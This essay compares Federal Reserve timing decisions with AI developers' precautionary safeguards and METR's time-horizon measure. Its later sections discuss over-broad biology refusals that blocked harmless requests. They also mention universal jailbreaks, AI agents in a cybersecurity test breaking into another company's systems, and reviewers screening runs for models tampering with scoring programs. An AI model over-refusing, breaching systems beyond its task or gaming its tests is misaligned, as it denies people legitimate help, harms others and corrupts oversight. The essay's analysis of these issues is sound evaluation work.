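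When unemployment fell to the estimated natural rate and inflation didn't change, officials concluded that the estimate had been too high and lowered it. In September 2017 the median official's estimate of long-run unemployment was 4.6 per cent, according to Market News' *Fed Economic Projections Vs. Previous Estimates* (2017). By August 2018 actual unemployment was 3.9 per cent, and some officials lowered their estimates again in September 2019. An estimate that is lowered after unemployment falls can't give much warning of rising inflation.

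The Federal Reserve still raised interest rates by a quarter of a point in December 2015, and did so eight more times by the end of 2018, although inflation had run below its 2 per cent target for most of the previous six years. President Trump was among those who complained about the increases.

The argument that these increases sacrificed jobs depends on how little inflation they could have prevented. Using a chart from the Council of Economic Advisers, CEPR estimated that holding unemployment a full point below the natural rate for a year would add only about 0.1 points to inflation, about a ninth of the effect that Staiger and colleagues had found two decades earlier. If that estimate is right, and if a point of unemployment represents roughly 1.6 million jobs, the Federal Reserve was giving up many jobs to prevent very little inflation. CEPR (2015) also calculated that if the Federal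 Reserve had held unemployment at 5.5 per cent, close to the Congressional Budget Office's earlier estimate of the natural rate, another 563,000 people would have been out of work in the third quarter of 2015.

That last figure describes a policy the Federal Reserve did not follow, so it doesn't measure the harm from the rate increases the Fed did make. Unemployment kept falling while rates went up, and any lost jobs were ones that employers would have created sooner without the increases. Powell argued that the gradual increases were part of the reason the economy had not overheated. This is hard to refute, because inflation would have stayed low whether the increases had worked or had not been needed. I think they came somewhat too early, given how long inflation had been below target. But the harm from a false alarm is much harder to establish than the harm from the inflation of the 1970s,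 which everyone could see.

### What Powell took from the two episodes

Powell compared the natural rates to stars that policymakers are supposed to steer by, and warned that they are sometimes far from where they seem to be. In the 1970s, he said, officials put too much weight on their estimate of the natural rate and too little on signs that people were coming to expect higher inflation. Greenspan's committee avoided this mistake with a simple approach that Powell summed up as "Let's wait one more meeting". If clearer signs of inflation appeared by then, the committee would start raising rates. It expected those signs at meeting after meeting, but inflation kept drifting down.

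Less faith in weak estimates of the natural rate would have meant higher interest rates in 1970 but lower ones in 1996, so the same lesson supports opposite actions. In both cases, inflation itself and people's expectations of it were a better guide than the estimated gap.

Powell did not think this settled the matter, because inflation was becoming a worse guide too. It now responded less to a tight labour market, partly because people trusted the Federal Reserve to bring it back to target. Before the recessions of 2001 and 2008, the dangerous excesses had appeared mainly in financial markets rather than in inflation, so a committee that waited for inflation would have missed them. Powell wanted officials to look at a wider range of signs, and he defended slow, steady rate increases as a way to take both possible errors seriously. The Federal Reserve moved closer to waiting for inflation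 when it changed its framework in 2020.

Powell also discussed the economist William Brainard's principle that someone unsure how strong a medicine is should start with a smaller dose. He said this is bad advice in two cases, because doing too little is then more harmful than doing too much. The first is when officials are trying to prevent a severe event such as a financial crisis, and the second is when people begin to lose confidence that inflation will come back down. Most capability thresholds concern severe events, so they fall under Powell's first exception, unlike the 1990s case that an AI developer might cite in favour of patience.

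Economists are debating whether AI has moved the natural rates again. US output per hour has grown by about 2.5 per cent a year since 2023, compared with 1.1 per cent before the pandemic. The St. Louis Fed suggests that the 1990s may offer guidance, though it considers AI's effect on overall productivity still unclear. Barlevy, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy*, argue that the appropriate interest rate depends largely on whether people expect the gains. In their model, a surprise increase of one point in productivity growth calls for rates about 0.75 points lower. If everyone expects the increase, people start spending the gains before they arrive, and rates should be about 0.5 points higher. If the central bank then waits for inflation before acting, inflation rises more and the bank eventually has to raise rates further. Christopher Waller, a Federal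 Reserve governor, doubts that the extra spending would be large.

### Why the Federal Reserve could afford to wait

The committee met eight times a year. Staiger and colleagues estimate that inflation rises by 0.9 points in a year when unemployment is one point below the natural rate, so waiting for one more meeting would have added roughly a tenth of a point. The actual increase would have been somewhat larger, because interest rates take a year or more to work. Even so, being wrong by a point for two years would have raised inflation by about 1.5 points, from around 3 per cent. The committee would have seen this in the monthly price figures long before it became serious.

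The Fed could also have reversed the damage. In 1999 and 2000, Greenspan and his colleagues worried that rising share prices were pushing spending beyond what the economy could supply, and they raised rates six times in less than a year. Doing the same in 1997 would have slowed growth and reduced employment somewhat, but inflation would probably have come back down without a deep recession, because people still expected it to stay low. By the late 1970s, people no longer expected low inflation, and Volcker needed a deep recession to bring it down.

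## The Federal Reserve from 2020 to 2022: waiting for inflation to appear

On 27 August 2020 the Federal Reserve adopted a new strategy, partly to avoid repeating the rate increases of 2015 to 2018, which many officials now thought had come too early. In *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*, Powell (2020) gave the low inflation of those years as one reason for the change. He also worried that the Federal Reserve would have little room to cut interest rates in a recession because they were already so low, and that it would have even less if people came to expect inflation below 2 per cent.

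Under the old strategy, officials responded to "deviations" of employment from its maximum level, roughly the most employment the economy can sustain without rising inflation. The new strategy replaced "deviations" with "shortfalls". Officials would still try to raise employment when it was too low, but they would no longer raise interest rates just because employment was above their estimate of the maximum. They would wait for signs of unwanted inflation or some other danger.

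The other main change was average inflation targeting. After a period of inflation below 2 per cent, the Federal Reserve would aim for inflation moderately above 2 per cent "for some time", so that it averaged 2 per cent. Powell gave no formula for the average and said officials "would not hesitate to act" if inflationary pressures became excessive.

Three weeks later, on 16 September, the Federal Reserve (2020) set conditions for raising its interest rate, which was then between 0 and 0.25 per cent. It expected to leave the rate there until employment had reached its maximum, inflation had risen to 2 per cent, and inflation was on track to exceed 2 per cent moderately for some time. All three conditions had to hold, and a forecast could satisfy only the last. An escape clause allowed a change of policy if risks emerged that could stop the Federal Reserve from reaching its goals. It never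 used the clause, according to Romer and Romer (2024), in *Did the Federal Reserve's 2020 Policy Framework Limit Its Response to Inflation?*

Two members of the rate-setting committee voted against this guidance, for opposite reasons. Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Fed wanted more freedom to raise rates once the recovery was on track. Neel Kashkari of the Minneapolis Fed wanted the committee to promise not to raise them until underlying inflation had reached 2 per cent on a sustained basis.

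The guidance resembled a conditional scaling commitment, since officials would let the expansion continue until they observed a stated condition. But it was more restrictive in that the Federal Reserve had announced that it did not expect to respond before then. An AI developer's policy usually sets the latest point at which the company must respond and leaves it free to respond sooner.

### From the first reading to the last rate rise

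Inflation in this table is the 12-month change in the price index the Federal Reserve targets, as first published. Most of the figures come from Romer and Romer and from Eggertsson and Kohn (2023), in *The Inflation Surge of the 2020s*.

| Date | What happened | Figures at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Inflation passes 2 per cent | Unemployment 6.1 per cent |
| April 2021 | The committee attributes the rise to transitory factors | Inflation above 3 per cent |
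| September 2021 | Officials raise their inflation forecasts, but none suggests raising rates before late 2022 | Inflation 4.2 per cent, unemployment 5.2 per cent |
| 15 December 2021 | The committee drops the word "transitory" | Inflation 5 per cent in October, unemployment 4.2 per cent |
| 16 March 2022 | First rate rise | Unemployment 3.8 per cent |
| June 2022 | Inflation peaks | Inflation 6.8 per cent |
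| July 2023 | Last rate rise, 5.25 points in total | Unemployment about 3.5 per cent |

Officials took about nine months to recognise the problem, from March to December 2021. Collecting data took very little of that time, because officials generally had each month's price figures within four weeks. The government published the figures for May 2021 on 25 June, for example. For the other eight months, officials knew that inflation was above target and expected it to come down by itself. In June their median forecast implied that prices would rise at an annual rate of only 2.4 per cent for the rest of the year.

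Fed officials had some evidence for this. The pandemic had disrupted particular industries, and an inflation measure that left out food, energy, housing and used cars surged in the spring and seemed to have peaked by midsummer, but it began climbing again in September. Nearly all private forecasters made the same mistake.

The delay in deciding lasted another three months, from December 2021 to March 2022. At the December meeting, officials agreed that inflation had more than met their conditions. Most thought employment could reach its maximum fairly soon, and the median forecast was for unemployment of 3.5 per cent by the end of 2022. They still left the rate near zero because employment had not yet reached its maximum. The delay was closer to six months if one dates the recognition to the autumn, when officials raised their forecasts and began winding down the Federal Reserve's bond purchases.

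The San Francisco Fed's *What If?* (2022) estimates that a change in interest rates takes at least a year to affect inflation substantially, so the first rise would not have had a substantial effect until about March 2023. The Fed also had to raise the rate by about 2.5 points, over several meetings, just to stop stimulating the economy.

The three delays add up to about two years: nine months to recognise the problem, three to decide and twelve for the decision to work. Officials could not have shortened the last twelve months. Inflation peaked only three months after the first interest rate rise, so higher rates can't have been the main reason it started to fall.

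### Two measures of the same labour market

The guidance required maximum employment before the first rate rise, but nobody could measure maximum employment. In March 2021, unemployment was 2 percentage points above officials' estimate of its long-run level, and 76.9 per cent of people aged 25 to 54 had a job, compared with 80.5 per cent before the pandemic. Both figures suggested that millions of people could still return to work before employers had to compete for workers.

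The number of job vacancies per unemployed person suggested the opposite. It had averaged 0.63 between 1993 and 2008, when inflation was stable, but it was already 0.88 in March 2021. In May it passed 1, which economists have long used as a definition of full employment, and it was about 2 when the Federal Reserve first raised rates. Eggertsson and Kohn think the new jobs often didn't suit the people looking for work, because the pandemic had led people to buy more goods and fewer services. Some older workers had also retired early.

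By the vacancy measure, the economy reached full employment in May 2021, ten months before officials decided it had. Kaplan and researchers at the Dallas Fed published a warning that month, based partly on vacancies, but it had little effect on the committee. In September John Williams, the committee's vice chairman, described demand for workers as very high but still thought the economy was a long way from maximum employment. Romer and Romer conclude that officials were aiming for a tighter labour market than the natural rate implied, because they hoped it would help people who usually have trouble finding work.

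Eggertsson and Kohn suggest another reason for discounting the vacancy figures. The new strategy treated too little employment, but not too much, as a failure, so officials had reason to give more weight to the figures that showed idle workers. Similarly, someone with two conflicting weather forecasts may sensibly take a raincoat even if the dry forecast is more reliable, because getting soaked is worse than carrying a coat.

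### Supply, demand and the guidance

Some economists had predicted high inflation. In February 2021 the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers warned that President Biden's $1.9 trillion relief plan was more than three times as large as the shortfall in output it was meant to fill. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, also worried that so much spending would overheat the labour market.

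Inflation then rose even more than the critics had predicted, but Blanchard later concluded that the labour market had not been the main cause at first. Bernanke and Blanchard (2025), in *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?*, built a model in which wages depend on expected prices and on vacancies per unemployed person. Prices depend on wages, energy, food and shortages, and people adjust their expectations as inflation changes. They estimated most of these relationships on data from before the pandemic. They then fed in what happened from 2020 onwards, to see how much inflation each factor could account for. (Ben Bernanke was the Federal Reserve's chairman until 2014.)

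Bernanke and Blanchard estimated in a 2023 draft that inflation would have stayed at about 2 per cent or slightly higher without the pandemic's shocks. Shortages were the largest cause of inflation in the second quarter of 2021. Energy prices explain much of the rise from late 2021 to mid-2022, and much of the fall afterwards. The labour market held inflation down in early 2021 and then slowly began to push it up. In their model, a one-time jump in energy prices mostly stops affecting inflation within a quarter, but a lasting increase of 0.5 in vacancies per unemployed person raises inflation by about 0.7 percentage points after a year and a half and 1 point after three years. On this account, officials were right that most of the early inflation would pass, but more persistent inflation was building up while they waited.

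Ten other central banks asked for the same analysis of their own countries. Axios' *Top economists give clues on what's next for global inflation* (2024) reports that labour markets had become tight almost everywhere but played almost no part in the initial surge in inflation. The other countries had not adopted the Federal Reserve's strategy, which makes it harder to blame that strategy for most of the inflation.

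But the decomposition does not cleanly separate supply from demand. Cars were scarce partly because factories lacked parts and partly because households had money to spend on them, and both count as shortages in the model. A tight labour market also raises prices only through wages in the model, whereas Eggertsson and Kohn cite research in which it also has a direct effect and makes supply shocks more inflationary. Beckworth and Horan (2025), in *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?*, go further and attribute most of the inflation to total demand. The disagreement matters because higher interest rates can reduce spending on cars but can't produce the missing parts.

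Economists disagree more about which part of the 2020 strategy delayed the response than about whether the strategy delayed it. Romer and Romer looked for officials' reasons in the committee's statements and minutes and its leaders' speeches. They found that average inflation targeting hardly mattered, because prices had risen at an average annual rate of 3.8 per cent between August 2020 and May 2021, and officials expected inflation to stay above 2 per cent. The word "shortfalls" hardly mattered either, since officials thought employment was below its maximum until March 2022. Romer and Romer attribute the delay to the ambitious employment goal and the requirement to reach it before raising rates.

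Eggertsson and Kohn put more blame on "shortfalls" and average inflation targeting. Cardamone, Consolvo and colleagues (2025) compared how interest rates responded to inflation before and after 2020, and found that after 2020 the Federal Reserve seemed to respond to average inflation instead of current inflation. This is only limited evidence about officials' motives, because in the paper's model a central bank that targets average inflation behaves much like one that changes its rate gradually, so a delay with another cause could produce a similar pattern.

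The minutes from December 2021 are the best evidence against the guidance, because by then officials had stopped relying on the forecast that inflation would pass. Before the autumn, that forecast would probably have kept rates near zero even under the old strategy. The guidance therefore probably added three to six months, less than half of the total delay. In April 2021, a couple of officials had warned that inflation could reach unwelcome levels before it was evident enough to prompt a response. Powell said in November 2022 that he probably wouldn't make the same promise again, and that a return of inflation had seemed unlikely after so many years without it.

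### What an earlier rise would have achieved

The San Francisco Fed's study estimates which interest rate policy would have been best if officials had known in March 2021 exactly what was coming. It starts from the actual course of inflation and unemployment and adds the estimated effects of a different interest rate, based on rate changes between 1990 and 2007. The best policy would have been to raise the rate by about 1 percentage point immediately and to nearly 2 per cent by early 2022.

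Inflation in mid-2022 would then have been about 1 point lower, and unemployment about 2 points higher, at around 6 per cent. These estimates are uncertain, with ranges of 0.2 to 2 points for inflation and 1 to 3 points for unemployment. Keeping inflation low throughout would have taken unemployment above 10 per cent. Reifschneider (2024), in *US monetary policy and the recent surge in inflation*, reached a similar conclusion with a large model of the US economy. In his simulations, the Federal Reserve sets interest rates by a standard formula from early 2021 and judges the labour market by vacancies, so it raises rates sooner and much further. This does little to reduce inflation in 2021 and 2022, but it probably brings it back to 2 per cent sooner.

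If these estimates are right, even perfect foresight would have removed only about a fifth of the nearly 5-point overshoot. But the estimates depend on how strongly unemployment affects inflation, and the San Francisco Fed measured this in a period when the effect was weak. Eggertsson and Kohn think the effect becomes much stronger once vacancies outnumber the unemployed. If so, raising rates earlier would have prevented more inflation and put fewer people out of work. They also argue that an earlier start would have let the Fed raise rates more gradually, with less strain on the financial system.

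### Inflation fell without a recession

In 2022 many economists expected that bringing inflation down would require a recession, as it had under Volcker. Money and Banking's *Tight labor market*, a commentary by two economists, said a large fall in inflation was highly unlikely without a recession. In May 2022 Powell said that avoiding a recession was possible in principle, because employers could cut vacancies instead of jobs. A year later, Bernanke and Blanchard still thought the Federal Reserve would probably have to slow the economy.

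Unemployment stayed between 3.4 and 3.6 per cent from May 2022 to July 2023, while the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate above 5 per cent. Unemployment then rose by almost a percentage point by the summer of 2024 and was 4.2 per cent in July 2025. By then, inflation had fallen from 6.8 to 2.6 per cent. In *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review*, Powell (2025) attributed the fall to the rate increases, the end of supply disruptions and the public's continued confidence that inflation would return to 2 per cent.

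Defenders of the wait see this as evidence that waiting did little lasting harm. If inflation fell because factories and shipping recovered, higher rates in 2021 would have put people out of work to fight a problem that was going away. Employ America (2025), a group that campaigns for full employment, credits the "shortfalls" approach with helping the economy recover quickly from the 2020 recession. Reifschneider also doubts that earlier rate increases would have been worth the lost jobs.

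The critics draw a different conclusion from the same figures. If employers responded to higher rates mainly by cutting vacancies, earlier increases would also have put few people out of work, and the San Francisco Fed's estimate of 2 extra percentage points of unemployment was too pessimistic. Waiting also did harm. By August 2025, inflation had been above target for more than four years, and Powell acknowledged that it had hurt the people who could least afford higher prices.

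Romer and Romer add that the Federal Reserve has usually been less fortunate. They looked for periods since 1967 when its staff expected unemployment to average at least half a percentage point below the natural rate over the coming year. Inflation rose in all four such periods before 1990. The period in the late 1990s ended in a stock market crash, and only the one in 2017 and 2018 led to no serious problem. They warn against relying too much on so few cases, especially because their natural rates for the years before 1989 were estimated later and may partly reflect the inflation that followed.

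Investors' forecasts of inflation five to ten years ahead barely moved in 2021 and 2022, unlike in the 1970s. The critics' best argument is that this allowed the Federal Reserve to start raising rates late without having to cause a deep recession to regain people's trust. Eggertsson and Kohn point out that the stable forecasts may also have persuaded officials that the inflation would pass without much action. But investors probably expected low inflation because they trusted the Federal Reserve to raise rates if necessary, so their forecasts were poor evidence that higher rates were unnecessary.

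### The revision of August 2025

Powell announced a revised strategy on 22 August 2025. The Federal Reserve dropped its plan to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later, and Powell said the plan had proved irrelevant. It also removed the word "shortfalls". Powell said officials had never meant the word as a promise to stop acting in advance or to ignore a tight labour market, but people had sometimes taken it as one. When employment and inflation called for different policies, officials would again weigh the two goals against each other, as they had before 2020. The September 2020 guidance had instead required them to reach maximum employment first, however high inflation was.

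The revision kept part of what officials had learned in the 2010s. It states that employment may sometimes be above real-time estimates of its maximum "without necessarily creating risks to price stability", and it did not restore the practice of raising rates whenever unemployment fell below the estimated natural rate. Powell said that acting in advance would probably be justified if a tight labour market or anything else threatened price stability.

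In 2024, Romer and Romer had recommended going further. They wanted officials to respond to employment above its maximum as well as below it, base decisions on forecasts, and make few explicit promises about future rates. They accepted that some early rate increases would be false alarms, but argued that decisions based on current conditions would be wrong more often, because rate changes take so long to affect the economy. The 2025 strategy allows officials to act on a forecast but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be, and it still sets no numerical goal for employment.

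## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025: adding safeguards before a danger was confirmed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. The company had not established that the model needed them, but its tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold for requiring them. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, had waited in 2021 for evidence that employment had reached its goal.

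Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding their weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added protection against more sophisticated attackers, though not governments. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic also had to upgrade its safeguards if it had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

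### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

In the most realistic test, a controlled trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, which Anthropic uses for comparison because they are the easiest alternative to an AI model. The other groups could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

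Anthropic judged that the risk would stay acceptable if participants using the model scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the control group, and that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points, for a ratio of 2.53. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, and 1.53 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Every participant made at least one critical error.

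Opus 4 was therefore inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with groups this small. If the 13 points describe how much individual participants differed, each average is uncertain by about 4 points, and the true ratio could easily be from 2.0 to 3.3. If they describe the uncertainty of the averages, the range is 1.3 to 6.3, which includes both cut-offs. The trial also could not have reached the upper cut-off, because with the control group at 25 per cent, even perfect scores would have given a ratio of only 4.

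The other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant extra risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50 per cent rules the danger out; above 80 per cent rules it in | 83 and 72 per cent |
| Knowledge questions written by specialists | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
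| Virology questions with images | The experts' average, 22.1 per cent | Above it, as the previous model already was |

One virology score was above the level at which Anthropic would consider the danger present, while the knowledge score was slightly below the previous model's 18. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the models for three days. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

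### Who has to prove what

Tests of whether a model is dangerous can be slow or contradict each other, as they did for Opus 4. If a developer has to add safeguards only after someone has shown that its model is dangerous, it will release the model without them when the tests are inconclusive. Requiring safeguards unless the developer has shown that the model is safe means that poor measurement leads to false alarms instead of missed dangers.

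The difference can be large, like the six years between the earliest and latest dates at which a central bank could have acted in the 1990s. Under the first standard, a developer in a hurry is better off with weak tests. The second also gives a developer a reason to improve its tests, because it can skip the safeguards if it convincingly demonstrates safety.

Anthropic calls the two kinds of evidence "rule-in" and "rule-out". Most of its 2025 tests were rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests set a higher bar and are harder to run because they usually need trials with people. A low score on a rule-out test can mislead if the test fails to draw out what the model can do, so Anthropic tested versions that did not refuse requests and gave them search tools and more time to reason.

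Rule-out tests also become less useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models mostly scored below human experts on public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge in early 2023, but later clearly exceeded them on most. Once models do well on every quick test, the standard requires safeguards for all the models, including any that are harmless.

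### OpenAI's decision two months later

OpenAI announced its plans in June 2025, before it had a model that might require them. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, it said it expected forthcoming models to reach its "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats. It said it would not release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk, and it rejected waiting to see whether an attack happened before deciding on safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the severe harm it is meant to prevent as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

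On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks, and treated it as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together carry a model across it even if each looked minor. This is a good reason for precaution, because a company that compares each model only with the last one may never see a change large enough to alarm it.

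The improvement was modest. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio chose ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. On hard virology questions it did no better than o3. Seven outside experts found that ChatGPT agent could save trained people days of research, but that some of its mistakes could set a moderately experienced person back by months.

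OpenAI also ran a larger trial than Anthropic's. People with scientific training outside biology took two one-hour quizzes, one with search engines and one with ChatGPT agent as well. The average score on one topic was 44.7 per cent without the agent and 50.5 with it, and on the other it was 37.8 without and 36.9 with. Each average came from 33 to 48 people, which was enough to detect a large effect, but the trial found none. The safeguards may explain this, because participants used a pre-release version of the product, and OpenAI cites the result as evidence that its safeguards work. The result therefore does not show that the precaution was unnecessary. Anthropic's participants used a model without safeguards, so only its trial measured what the model itself could contribute.

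OpenAI later gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary classification. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the first decision, pointed out that OpenAI was now calling a product safe because of its safeguards, whereas it had previously relied on the model's lack of dangerous abilities. A mistake in the safeguards therefore mattered much more.

### Safeguards built in advance

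The main new safeguard at both companies was a second AI system that monitors the first. Anthropic trained language models called classifiers to check users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The classifiers mainly guard against universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's defences. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find such jailbreaks and introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the theft of the weights because they are a very large file.

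OpenAI used a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, then a slower reasoning model to decide which answers were too dangerous to show. It also banned users who sought help with weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on early versions, which OpenAI fixed before release.

Both companies started preparing safeguards without waiting for a worrying test result. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that just after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next top model stronger safeguards whether or not tests showed a need. Sonnet 3.7 was well below the threshold but had improved on some of the relevant tests, and Anthropic wanted to be ready early and start finding faults in the safeguards. OpenAI had worked on its biological safeguards for more than a year and had already put early versions on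 o3, which was below its threshold. When the companies had to decide whether to apply the safeguards, they could do so with almost no delay.

### What false alarms cost

Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate. Refusing legitimate requests was probably the larger drawback. OpenAI set its reasoning monitor to catch as much as possible. On a set of difficult examples, the monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 35 per cent of what it flagged was harmless.

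In ordinary use, a much larger share of the blocked conversations would probably be harmless, because very few people ask about biology in order to hurt anyone. If 100 of every million biology conversations are dangerous, a monitor that catches 84 per cent of those and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the rest would stop 84 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones per million. Both companies therefore planned exemptions for organisations they had vetted, but a student or a small laboratory may find it hard to qualify.

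In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced Fable 5, a much more capable model whose safeguards passed risky questions to a weaker model. The company had set the safeguards cautiously so that it could release the model quickly, and they took effect in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions across all subjects. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August. If that was right, about six in seven of the earlier biology blocks had been unnecessary. Virologists and toxicologists remained restricted.

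Nobody has measured how much research these refusals delayed. But most of the affected users could still get an answer from a weaker model, and the company corrected much of the problem within two months. That made the refusals easier to recover from than job losses caused by a central bank raising interest rates too early.

### If the response had been a halt

Precaution was practical in 2025 because it did not stop either company from selling its product. The safeguards were ready, most customers would rarely notice them, and Anthropic could remove them if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

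If the required response had been a halt, Anthropic would have had to hold back its best model for an unknown length of time because of a trial with about nine people in each group. The company noted that judging a model takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and it released Opus 4 while still evaluating it. Under the rule-out standard, a halt lasts until someone can demonstrate safety, which may require a test that does not yet exist. A developer in that position has a strong reason to read unclear results as reassuring.

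OpenAI came closer to this situation in August 2026, over cybersecurity. It reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that one large training run did not resume until 28 August. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

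OpenAI's halt shows that a company can stop some of its work without proof of danger. But the halt was partial and lasted weeks, and OpenAI knew what it had to build before it could resume. The two-week stop also followed actual harm. An open-ended halt would be far more expensive, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise of one.

### Classifications in 2026

OpenAI still treats its models as High in biology and chemistry, most recently in its *GPT-5.6 August update*, which also rates cybersecurity as High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

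Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic places Claude Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It released that model's successor in two versions in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical researchers have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

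Anthropic has been less strict about the burden of proof at the higher threshold. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the 2025 standard, that much doubt could have been enough to treat the threshold as reached. *Section 2*, an outside summary of an earlier system card, notes that the policy Anthropic adopted in February puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

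The company responded to the doubt by adding protections against both kinds of weapon, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes. The paper proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds so that such decisions depend less on case-by-case judgement. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for new CB-2 tests and larger trials with people. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1 came out.

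## METR's time horizon: a measure that models outgrow

General tests of AI ability have gone out of date as quickly as tests of weapons knowledge. The best known is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 and has had to extend twice since. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The measure matters for conditional scaling commitments because a model that can finish long projects without help could also carry out long harmful ones, such as a cyberattack, or do much of the work of building its successor.

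### How METR computes it

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the results. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which is less distorted by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Where it has no reliable timings, it generally uses experts' estimates. The people know nothing about a task beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might need much less.

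METR then gives the same tasks to the model. It connects the model to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and use tools, and first adjusts this set-up on a small group of practice tasks. The model attempts each main task six times. Reviewers look for cheating in the runs, such as tampering with the scoring program, and check that the model's computing allowance was large enough. The whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

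Models succeed at most short tasks and fail at most long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which has a flattened S shape, to these results. One way to write the curve is:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half for any b. If b is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

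A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

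*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, even if every estimate were ten times too high, models would reach a given horizon only about two years later than the trend implied.

### Too few long tasks

METR needs tasks on both sides of the halfway point to locate it. METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. Adding a long task is expensive because METR must pay skilled people for days of work, and some of those people fail to complete it.

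If a model solves three of the five longest tasks, its true success rate on tasks of that kind could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. If it had solved 60 out of 100, the range would be about 50 to 70 per cent. Running each task six times doesn't narrow the range much, because a model tends to get the same result each time, as GPT-5 did on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

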